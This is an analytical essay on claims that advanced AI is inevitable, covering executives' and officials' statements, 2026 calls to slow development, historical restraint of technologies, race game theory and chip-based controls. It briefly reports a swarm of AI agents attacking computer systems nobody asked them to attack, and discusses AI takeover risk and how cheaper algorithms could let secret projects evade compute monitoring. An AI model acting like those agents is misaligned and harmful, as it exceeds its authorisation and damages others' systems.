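# Claims that advanced AI is inevitable, and whether they weaken resistance to it

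## What is claimed, and who claims it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Superhuman AI would exceed the best of them. Several large companies are trying to build both, and many people involved, including executives, investors, government officials and some critics, have said that advanced AI will arrive, spread or take over regardless of what anyone decides. Such statements are inevitability claims. Opponents of the industry suspect that these claims weaken resistance, since people who think they have already lost may not bother to resist. Testing that suspicion means asking separately whether the claims are true, whether people believe them, and how believing them affects people. The answers all depend on what the speakers said, which varies a good deal.

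In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it." He said the only move that would work was to steer the train, and that people could turn it ten degrees if they acted at once. Two months later O'Brien and Swenson (2025), in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' ditches Biden guardrails, 'red tape'*, quoted David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI: "Trying to stop it is like ordering the tides to stop." In May 2026 Arun Bahl, who runs a small AI company named Aloe, made a much milder claim in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*: "Some version of AI is inevitable, but we have choice."

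All three men were talking about inevitability, and they do not agree. Bahl is sure only that AI will not go away. Amodei thinks nobody can halt it but that people can change where it goes. Sacks compared it to something that nobody can either halt or redirect. At least five different claims go under the one word:

1. Some form of AI is here to stay.
2. Somebody will build AGI.
3. Nobody can stop or slow AI's development.
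4. Nobody can steer its form or its use.
5. AI will displace or destroy humans, whatever they do.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. People could keep using chatbots for a century without anyone building AGI. Somebody might build AGI even though a treaty could have prevented it. And even if nobody can halt a technology, who controls it and how it is used may still vary widely, which is the point of the remark about steering. Avriel Epps, an assistant professor at the University of California, Riverside, made a different distinction when she told Axios that the underlying technology would stay but denied that it must become "embedded in every aspect of our lives, become indispensable, or replace humans."

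RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos* describes a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, where the speakers had to answer one another. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, did not expect AGI at all, only a widening range of models with different levels of ability. Jonathan Ross, chief executive of the AI chip company Groq, also saw gradual improvement with no sudden leap to human-like thinking, but he insisted that the United States was in a race with China and had to accept that it was "riding a bull." Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, said that human control over AI was getting better every year. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner from the University of Montreal, thought Ng dangerously wrong about control. Bengio was the panelist most worried about AI, and also the one who thought governments could do something about the race.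 He answered Ross with the example of nuclear treaties, arguing that the two countries share an interest in avoiding a destructive race.

Two older ideas lie behind much of this talk. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it; the comparison with the tides is a nearly pure example. Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do, alone or together, can change the outcome. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, a determinist may cheerfully retrain for the jobs she expects to exist, while someone who doesn't believe technology follows its own course may still be a fatalist because he thinks money and lobbying have already settled the matter.

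Resistance to AI is any act that aims to stop, slow, limit or refuse it, such as backing regulation or a pause, voting, protesting, blocking construction, or declining to use it. The category is deliberately wide. It includes both someone who fully expects AGI and campaigns for safety rules and someone who won't open a chatbot.

### The companies

Amodei has argued the case at greater length than the other executives quoted here, and has also changed his mind about part of it. In the May 2025 interview, he forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He had just released new models that do some of that work, so his commercial interest was clear. CNN (2025) responded two days later that Amodei was a salesman with an interest in making "his product appear inevitable." That criticism is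 fair, but it doesn't explain why he also floated a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and pointed out that this would cost him money.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei took a much stronger position than he had before. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable," and thought its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor," and perhaps from the first use of fire. These are strong forms of both the claim that somebody will build AGI and the claim that nobody can stop it. But he thought the results depend largely on people, writing a few paragraphs later that whether humanity survives what it builds "will depend on our character and our determination as a species." He also described a "trap," in which trillions of dollars a year make it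 very hard for a civilization to restrain AI at all. A person could share this worry about money and politics without believing that the invention of the transistor made AI inevitable.

Other company heads have mostly made forecasts. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have, within the year, an AI able to work as "a sort of mid-level engineer." In his essay "The Intelligence Age," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared people today to a lamplighter of the past, who would have found modern prosperity unimaginable. Axios quoted the line as the optimistic reply to Amodei. Neither remark addresses whether anyone could prevent AI. Zuckerberg decides what Meta builds, so his forecast is partly a statement of intent, and listeners can learn little from it about what others could do to change his plans.

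Reporters often state the claim in its most absolute form. RCR Wireless summarized Ross's position as being that the race "cannot be stopped," but it directly quoted only his remarks about the race and the bull. Axios reported in May 2026 that executives at several leading laboratories regard AI as just as inevitable as the rise of the internet, but it did not name or quote any of them. In the 2025 piece, the Axios writers themselves said that market forces would keep pushing AI toward human-like reasoning, and that China would race ahead even if someone slowed progress in the United States. Amodei's line about steering came at the end of that article. People who follow AI through headlines therefore probably encounter a cruder claim than the one the executives would defend.

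### Officials and the race with China

Sacks is a former PayPal executive and one of the four technology investors who host the "All-In" podcast, where he made the remark about the tides. He called his position a middle road between those who want to speed AI up and those who fear it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, would speed up permits for data centers, promote exports of American AI, and have federal agencies limit funding for states whose AI rules might get in the way.

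That last provision is hard to reconcile with the comparison to the tides. If rules have no more effect on AI than a royal command has on the sea, there is little reason to discourage states from writing them. Sacks immediately gave a reason, "If we don't do it, somebody else will." His argument that a rule in one place just moves the work to another is coherent, but it is about rivals, chiefly China, rather than technology as such. The plan's drafters also evidently thought AI could be steered and expected a large customer to be able to shape what chatbots tell people, since O'Brien and Swenson reported that the plan would deny government contracts to companies whose systems showed "top-down ideological bias."

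Presenting the plan on July 23, 2025, Trump said, "We can't stop it. We can't stop it with politics" (transcript from Michigan Public, 2025). In context, "can't" sounds at least as much like "mustn't," because he had just compared the industry to a beautiful baby that the country must let thrive, and he went on to say that "we" can't stop it with foolish rules either. Without that context, the quotation reads as a clear claim that AI is inevitable. In September 2026, he objected to the regulation that AI companies were then requesting, saying that "if strongly implemented," it would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Someone who believes that thinks governments could stop AI companies but should not.

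Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, helped organize more than 100 groups against the plan, including labor unions and parents' organizations. She predicted that whenever they asked about jobs, air, water or children, they would hear the argument about rivals, "But what about China?"

Frederick Kempe, who heads the Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign-policy institute, writes for officials but is not one himself. In June 2026 he introduced the report of the Atlantic Council's commission on AI, on which he had served with business leaders whose companies make up roughly a quarter of the value of the US stock market. He wrote that the most important debate was "no longer whether or how fast the technology will advance" but who would guide "that inevitable advance." Yet he also drew from the report the message that "the future is ours to determine." These statements are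 consistent if he meant that people can choose AI's direction but not its speed. He treated the question of speed as settled without arguing that slowing was impossible. The heads of the leading laboratories reopened that question three months later.

Governments were using this kind of language well before the present race. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force, but their visions of what to do about it differed along cultural, political and economic lines. Those differences are some evidence against the view that the technology dictates its own use.

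### Critics who expect the worst

Some opponents of AI companies are also accused of talking as if AI's path were inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined one manifesto from each of three camps. They chose *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of superhuman AI, to represent those who fear extinction. They chose the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) to represent those who want to accelerate AI, and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent scholars of present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. Among other things, they checked whether each text leaves room for people to choose. They concluded that all three camps present AI's path as predetermined.

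The two authors' summaries of the texts do not strongly support the claim that each camp presents the future as inevitable. MIRI's writers state that superhuman AI "will be able to destroy us," but they also call for an "off switch" and for governments to halt its development or limit it strictly, which suggests they think it can be halted. Andreessen treats regulators as a serious obstacle to progress, which implies that regulation works. DAIR's researchers hold that communities may refuse harmful systems altogether. One text per camp is also thin evidence, and the two authors set out to examine how each camp constructs the future as inevitable, which comes close to assuming the answer.

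Their account of the history is better supported. They recount that Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005 presented it as certain that machines would overtake human intelligence. They are less convincing when they count the physicist Max Tegmark among those who consider AGI unavoidable, since Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause. They also see "a different fatalism" among scholars of AI's present harms, such as Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble, whose work they read as suggesting that the damage is too entrenched for governance to help. But in the same paragraph they credit these scholars with favoring regulation and informing the European Union's AI Act.

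MIRI claims that if someone builds superhuman AI whose goals do not match ours, it will disempower or kill everyone. Commentators often drop the "if." In *The AI Future*, an essay republished by the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026), a law fellow at the University of Texas, complains of a "sense of inevitable demise" in debates about AI. One of his examples is Lina Khan, who as head of the Federal Trade Commission put the odds of an AI catastrophe at around 15 percent. A 15 percent chance is alarming, but it does not make catastrophe inevitable. Frazier also writes that people who expect doom "presumably feel powerless," but he offers no evidence for this, and it would take surveys and experiments to find out.

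The unconditional version does turn up in ordinary life. The climate journalist Amy Westervelt reports that the principal of her children's school told her it was inevitable that humans would stop writing. Westervelt (2026), in *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, criticizes people who call such outcomes inevitable more harshly than those who deny that there is a problem. She describes moderates who agree that the "AI takeover" is a real crisis but treat it as unavoidable, when she thinks different choices would avoid it. She wants people to do everything possible to stop the building of data centers. She complains that the claim has spread far beyond those who profit from it. The principal is only one anecdote, but a search through executives' interviews would never find a speaker like this.

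### The calls to slow down in 2026

Laboratory leaders do not all say that nothing can slow AI. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

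A few days later, on September 12, Amodei published a long essay. "We must slow the pace at which we improve" AI models' capabilities, wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and progress since about the summer had become drastically faster. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face. That did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

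- Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

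Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported for The New York Times that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly posted that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. Together with Amodei, they spoke for most of the leading American laboratories. All four have money and reputation at stake in AI, and a company that is ahead may like the idea of everyone slowing together. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated plan would give developers time without loss of commercial advantage. Agreeing in a social media post also commits nobody to much.

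The practical question was whether competitors could lawfully agree to slow down. Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between them, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law. On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public agreement was an illegal deal that made the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down individually, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. This is awkward for the laboratories, whose employees had said that competition discouraged slowing down alone. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy," and at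 least one senator ruled out any waiver.

Amodei's position changed between January and September. In January he allowed for only "a slight moderation," in which export controls on chips would hold back authoritarian states for a few years and democracies would use part of that lead to be more cautious. By September he wanted limits on the pace of development itself, and hoped for an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous. His objection to earlier proposals also changed. In January he objected that if some slowed down, others would carry on. In September he said that nobody would have known how to use the time gained by the 2023 proposals, because models were then too weak to learn much from.

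He did not give up the claim about stopping. "Pacing," he wrote, would not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable," while proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. He also noted that the White House had by then issued an accord recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Between January and November, then, one of the best-known proponents of inevitability went from saying that AI could not be slowed down to saying that it must be.

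### "Cannot" and "will not"

"Nobody can stop AI" may mean that no group of people, however large and well organized, has the means to stop it, or that people have the means but will not use them. In the second case the obstacle is people's unwillingness, which can change. The table shows where the main speakers stand, as far as their statements make that clear.

| Speaker | Can people stop AI? | Can they slow it? | Can they steer it? |
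|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, January 2025 | No, in a reporter's paraphrase | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Not addressed | Governments can agree to ease the race | Yes, if research on control succeeds |
| Sacks, July 2025 | No | Not addressed | The plan he advised on assumes so |
| MIRI, 2025 | Yes, and they must | Yes | Only if someone solves the problem of its goals |
| Trump, 2025 and 2026 | Yes, and they must not | Yes, and they must not | Yes |
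| Amodei, January 2026 | No | Only slightly | Yes |
| Kempe, June 2026 | No; the advance is "inevitable" | Treats the question as closed | Yes |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September 2026 | Not addressed | Yes, and they should | Altman favors federal safety rules |
| Amodei, November 2026 | No, and they should not | Yes, and they must | Yes |

Among the speakers who answer "no" in the first column, those who give a reason point to other people's choices. Sacks says somebody else will do the work. Amodei said in January that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going, and "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop." These are claims that AI will not be stopped, worded as claims that it cannot be. No actor can stop it alone, because if one company quit, its rivals would continue. But to show that all of them together cannot stop it, one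 would need a further argument that they will never agree. The stronger claim, that AI cannot be stopped at all, appears only in the remarks about tides and transistors, which come with the least explanation.

Kempe and the unnamed executives who compare AI to the internet seem to be making only a forecast. They expect AI to advance but do not say what would happen if enough people tried to prevent it. A parenthesis in Amodei's November essay limits his own position in the same way. He wrote that Anthropic builds AI because he believes that people can do so safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He assumes that his company could stop but doubts that everyone else would follow.

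## Whether the claim is true: the arguments and the historical record

Most arguments that AI is inevitable are arguments that nobody can stop it for good. Even if they are right, resistance could still matter a great deal if it delayed AI by ten years or led to rules about what companies may build in the meantime.

The fullest case for the claim comes from the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all human work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of civilization. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order," whatever anyone chooses, and they think that bans "will only delay the inevitable." (The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.) If we add what other writers have said about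 rivals and about knowledge, the argument goes like this:

1. Once the ingredients of a technology exist, many groups can discover it independently, so nothing depends on any one of them.
2. The reward for building advanced AI is so large that somebody will always want to.
3. Since rivals will build it, no company or country can afford to hold back.
4. Once people know how to build it, nobody can make them forget.

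All of these are at least partly true. It is much less clear that they add up to the conclusion.

### Many inventors

Simultaneous discovery is common. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. They see a similar pattern in AI. They estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

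This is good evidence that one inventor who quits for reasons of conscience achieves little. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had cheap aluminum. But many people were free to look for a way to make it, and nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their case is little evidence of what happens when governments forbid the research or cut off the materials. The GPT-4 example even suggests that limiting the supply of chips could cause delay, because on this account the model could not be built until the chips were available.

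Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, also disputes how much societies converge. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not build carts. Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. These examples show that useful inventions can go unused for a very long time, but not that people can arrange this on purpose, since nobody banned carts. A determinist could also reply that wheels did eventually become common in Mexico. Drago reasonably answers that no evidence could count against a theory that allows any length of delay.

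### The size of the reward

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restrained some technologies. They argue that countries could regulate nuclear power heavily because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price, but that restraint fails whenever a technology has no substitute and offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages." They cite Catholic monarchies that tried to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Because AI might eventually do any task, they expect a country that refuses it to fall far behind.

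Three years earlier, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had argued almost the opposite in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), writing that the economic forces behind technology look "feebler than commonly thought." She lists valuable technologies that people slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Technologies also sometimes stall without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

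Grace's list is a quick compilation, partly guesswork by her own account, and it mixes cases of near-total abstention with cases of slow approval. It is strong evidence that people can delay valuable things by decades, but weaker evidence that they can forgo them permanently.

The reward also depends on the rules. Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, thinks that emerging technologies develop toward whatever makes money. But he concludes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation helps determine which uses make money. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He overstates its success in crediting it with close to half of electricity production (the world figure is nearer a third), and the world still burns enormous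 amounts of coal. Still, the subsidies did change companies' choice of which technology to build.

Barnett and colleagues deny that anyone can steer AI toward tools that assist workers and away from systems that replace them. They argue that a cleaner with a vacuum has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. This is a reasonable argument about costs, but it assumes that the law lets employers pick the cheapest option. Airlines, for example, still have to put pilots in the cockpit, even though autopilots do most of the flying. Drago expects a large market for AI that helps people keep their jobs, though he warns that it will shrink if too many customers lose their incomes first.

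He also accuses Mechanize's founders of making their theory unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology people did without can't have had decisive advantages. This objection has some merit. A fairer test is to look at what people stood to gain from a technology when they decided to hold back from it.

### Three technologies that people restrained

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it in February 1975 with containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged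 more dangerous. The conference kept the riskiest experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded in 1976, then began relaxing them within a few years as experience made the work look safer. By 1978, the young company Genentech and its partners had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

Biologists paused briefly and then shaped the field, without ever trying to stop it. Pausing was also easier for them than it would be for AI developers. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the people who wanted to do them were the ones asking for the pause, and hardly anyone had money at stake yet. Waiting seven months did a scientist little harm, but it could lose an AI company its customers. In 2026, as before, leading developers of a technology asked for restraint before anything terrible had happened.

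Human reproductive cloning is the best example of people holding back from a technology for a long time. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then outlawed cloning a person, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding declaration against human cloning, with 34 countries voting no. The United States never passed a federal ban. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, although Chinese scientists used a similar method to clone monkeys in 2018. Grace finds it notable that countries held back without explicitly coordinating, even though cloning or genetically altering people might have made those countries more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there imprisoned him.

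Barnett and colleagues call cloning "a genuine counterexample," but argue that we can learn little about AI from it because a clone would take decades to confer any advantage. They are right that the incentives differ. A cloned genius would have to grow up first, the procedure often fails, and most people find the idea repellent, whereas companies can sell a new AI model the week they finish it.

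Blinding laser weapons are harder to dismiss on grounds of timing, because an army could have used them at once. In the early 1990s, several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for export. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the Swedish government campaigned against them. In October 1995, governments agreed on a protocol that forbids using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it took effect in 1998. Both the United States and China joined. Armies have not made such lasers a regular weapon of war in the three decades since, though they kept lasers that dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors. Rival powers can therefore give up a usable weapon, although this one was easy to give up because armies already had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier.

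In all three cases the reward was small, slow to arrive or easy to replace. The cases fit the narrower claim by Barnett and colleagues, that people cannot forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages, better than the sweeping claim about the whole future of civilization. However, few technologies test the narrower claim.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues prefer to test the claim against nuclear weapons. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold fission results that might help Germany, but this failed to stop the development of the bomb. The United States used it in 1945, and the Soviet Union had its own four years later.

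Governments later did much better at limiting nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Most of the world has since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons now. South Africa built six and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Barnett and colleagues write that "many countries" developed nuclear weapons, but nine is a small share of the world's more than 190 countries.

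In one way, AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because products like chatbots earn revenue. Many countries could also do without a bomb because a nuclear-armed ally promised to protect them. Building a bomb also takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and require large plants that inspectors can look for. Whether AI has an equivalent bottleneck depends mostly on chips.

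Biological weapons are a worse precedent for an AI treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history for about two decades. The convention had no system of inspections. Anyone proposing an AI treaty has to explain why a government would not sign it and then develop the banned systems in a hidden data center.

### Rivals

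The usual argument about rivals is that AI is an arms race in which building is always the better move. Grace tested this with a simple game in which each player has ten units. A player who builds loses one unit, but takes all ten of the other's units if the other doesn't build. If both build, neither takes anything. Building is then better whatever the rival does, because a player gains 9 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't build, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the rival does.

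Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is some probability *p* of a catastrophe in which both players lose ten units. Building alone is then worth 9 − 20*p* on average. Building against a rival who also builds is worth −1 − 10*p*, while holding back against such a rival is worth −10, since one loses everything either way. Grace works through the case where *p* is 50 percent. Solving for other values gives the following best moves:

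| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Best move if the rival holds back | Best move if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle row, each side should race only if it expects the other to. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and a loss of ten units is surely too small for human extinction. If a catastrophe is counted as a loss of 1,000 units instead, the middle row starts at a risk of just under 1 percent and still ends at 90 percent. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent, which would fall well inside that range.

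The game leaves out a lot, including the profits and medical benefits that a builder would gain even without a rival. It also assumes that both sides agree on the danger. If one thinks the risk is negligible, it will race, and the other's best move is then to race too. But the game undercuts the idea that rivalry necessarily makes AI unstoppable. For a wide range of risks, the obstacle is that neither side trusts the other to hold back, and governments have sometimes solved this problem with inspections and treaties.

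The United States and China have made a modest start on negotiating about AI. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In late November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. Neither agreement slows AI development, but both are hard to reconcile with the view that the two countries can't negotiate about AI at all.

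A company can also hold back a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic postponed work on a new model. According to a passage from Amodei's November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, a company acting alone can wait for weeks or perhaps a few months without falling too far behind, but longer delays require rivals to join in.

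The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects to Mechanize's argument on broader grounds. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he concedes that humanity is poorly coordinated today, but he thinks it is getting better at acting deliberately and that a civilization able to do so could choose among technologies. The nuclear treaties give this view some support. Better coordination could still come too late, for example if it takes fifty years to develop and is needed within three.

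### Knowledge, chips and algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument from knowledge bluntly in 2022, in a passage Grace quotes. "GPUs are everywhere," he wrote, referring to the chips that train AI, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If every powerful actor refrained from building such AI, he argued, they would only gain time, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

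Governments can't erase published algorithms, any more than the United States could recall encryption software from the internet. They could more easily restrict AI chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. A government that wanted to copy this supply chain would need years, even with good blueprints. The United States already uses export controls to limit what China can buy. A handful of countries acting together could restrict the supply of new AI chips far more effectively than Catholic monarchs could restrict printing presses.

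However, as algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, so a regulator using that threshold would have missed many of these models.

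Better algorithms would make a ban harder to enforce. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated speed. At 40 percent of that speed, about 32,000 chips would need three months to perform 10^26 operations. A data center of that size uses as much electricity as more than 30,000 American homes, so it would be difficult to hide. If better algorithms cut the number of operations required to a third, about 11,000 chips would be enough. A second improvement of the same size would reduce the number to under 4,000, which many ordinary buildings could house.

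Within a day, backslashN (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the disclosure was "really bad news" for treaties that depend on monitoring computing power. One of these is Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Developers would publish their algorithmic advances, which is safe only if governments are watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. A third, Vladimir Nesov, replied that much depends on the computing power required for the most dangerous capabilities, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26 operations.

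Chips also limit how fast algorithms improve, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help very little in small training runs. In his made-up example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. Davidson doubts this would do much to slow companies that already have enormous data centers. But a secret project with a few thousand chips would get much less out of the techniques those companies published.

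Governments could probably delay advanced AI by years by controlling chips if the main chip-producing countries cooperate, but the longer they wait to start, the shorter the delay they could achieve. They couldn't prevent it forever this way, because the chips already sold will keep working for a while, algorithms will keep improving, and other countries will eventually learn to make chips.

A pacing agreement could limit more than the number of chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures as a start. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well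 enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply, but sees drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so companies could make their models much more capable without changing the number.

### How long a delay would have to be

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to slow AI development without requiring anyone to switch off a data center. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check, and the companies would shift most of the computing power they use to make models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly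 improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

Their colleague Eli Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far shorter, so Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to reach an international deal. If China's leaders turned out to be determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

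This is a long way from stopping AI forever, but Grace didn't expect that either. "You probably aren't going to avoid AGI forever," she wrote, and she allowed that huge efforts might buy only a couple of years. She thought those years could matter a lot because safety research would continue, relations between governments would change, and the public might come to support a longer delay, as people changed their minds very quickly about the coronavirus in February 2020. She also suspected that people who dismiss slowing AI mistakenly treat a delay that can't last forever as if it would last no time at all.

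## Theory: how expecting AI to win could change what people do

Claims that AI is inevitable might weaken resistance in several ways. People who could delay AI may not try because they think trying is hopeless. People who expect AI to win may also wait for others who never come forward, keep quiet about their objections, or gradually stop objecting. Companies and governments that expect rivals to build AI may see no harm in building it first. But hearing that they have no choice could also make some people angry enough to fight.

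### Futility

Political scientists often treat voting as a kind of bet, and the same reasoning applies to campaigning, striking or writing to a legislator. A person acts if

chance of making the difference × benefit > cost.

Suppose someone values a law limiting AI at $1,000, and campaigning for it would cost her $5. If she thinks her effort has a 1% chance of deciding whether the law passes, that effort is worth $10 on average, so she campaigns. Then she becomes convinced that AI is nearly unstoppable and lowers her estimate to 0.4%. Her effort is now worth only $4, so she doesn't campaign, although she wants the law as much as before.

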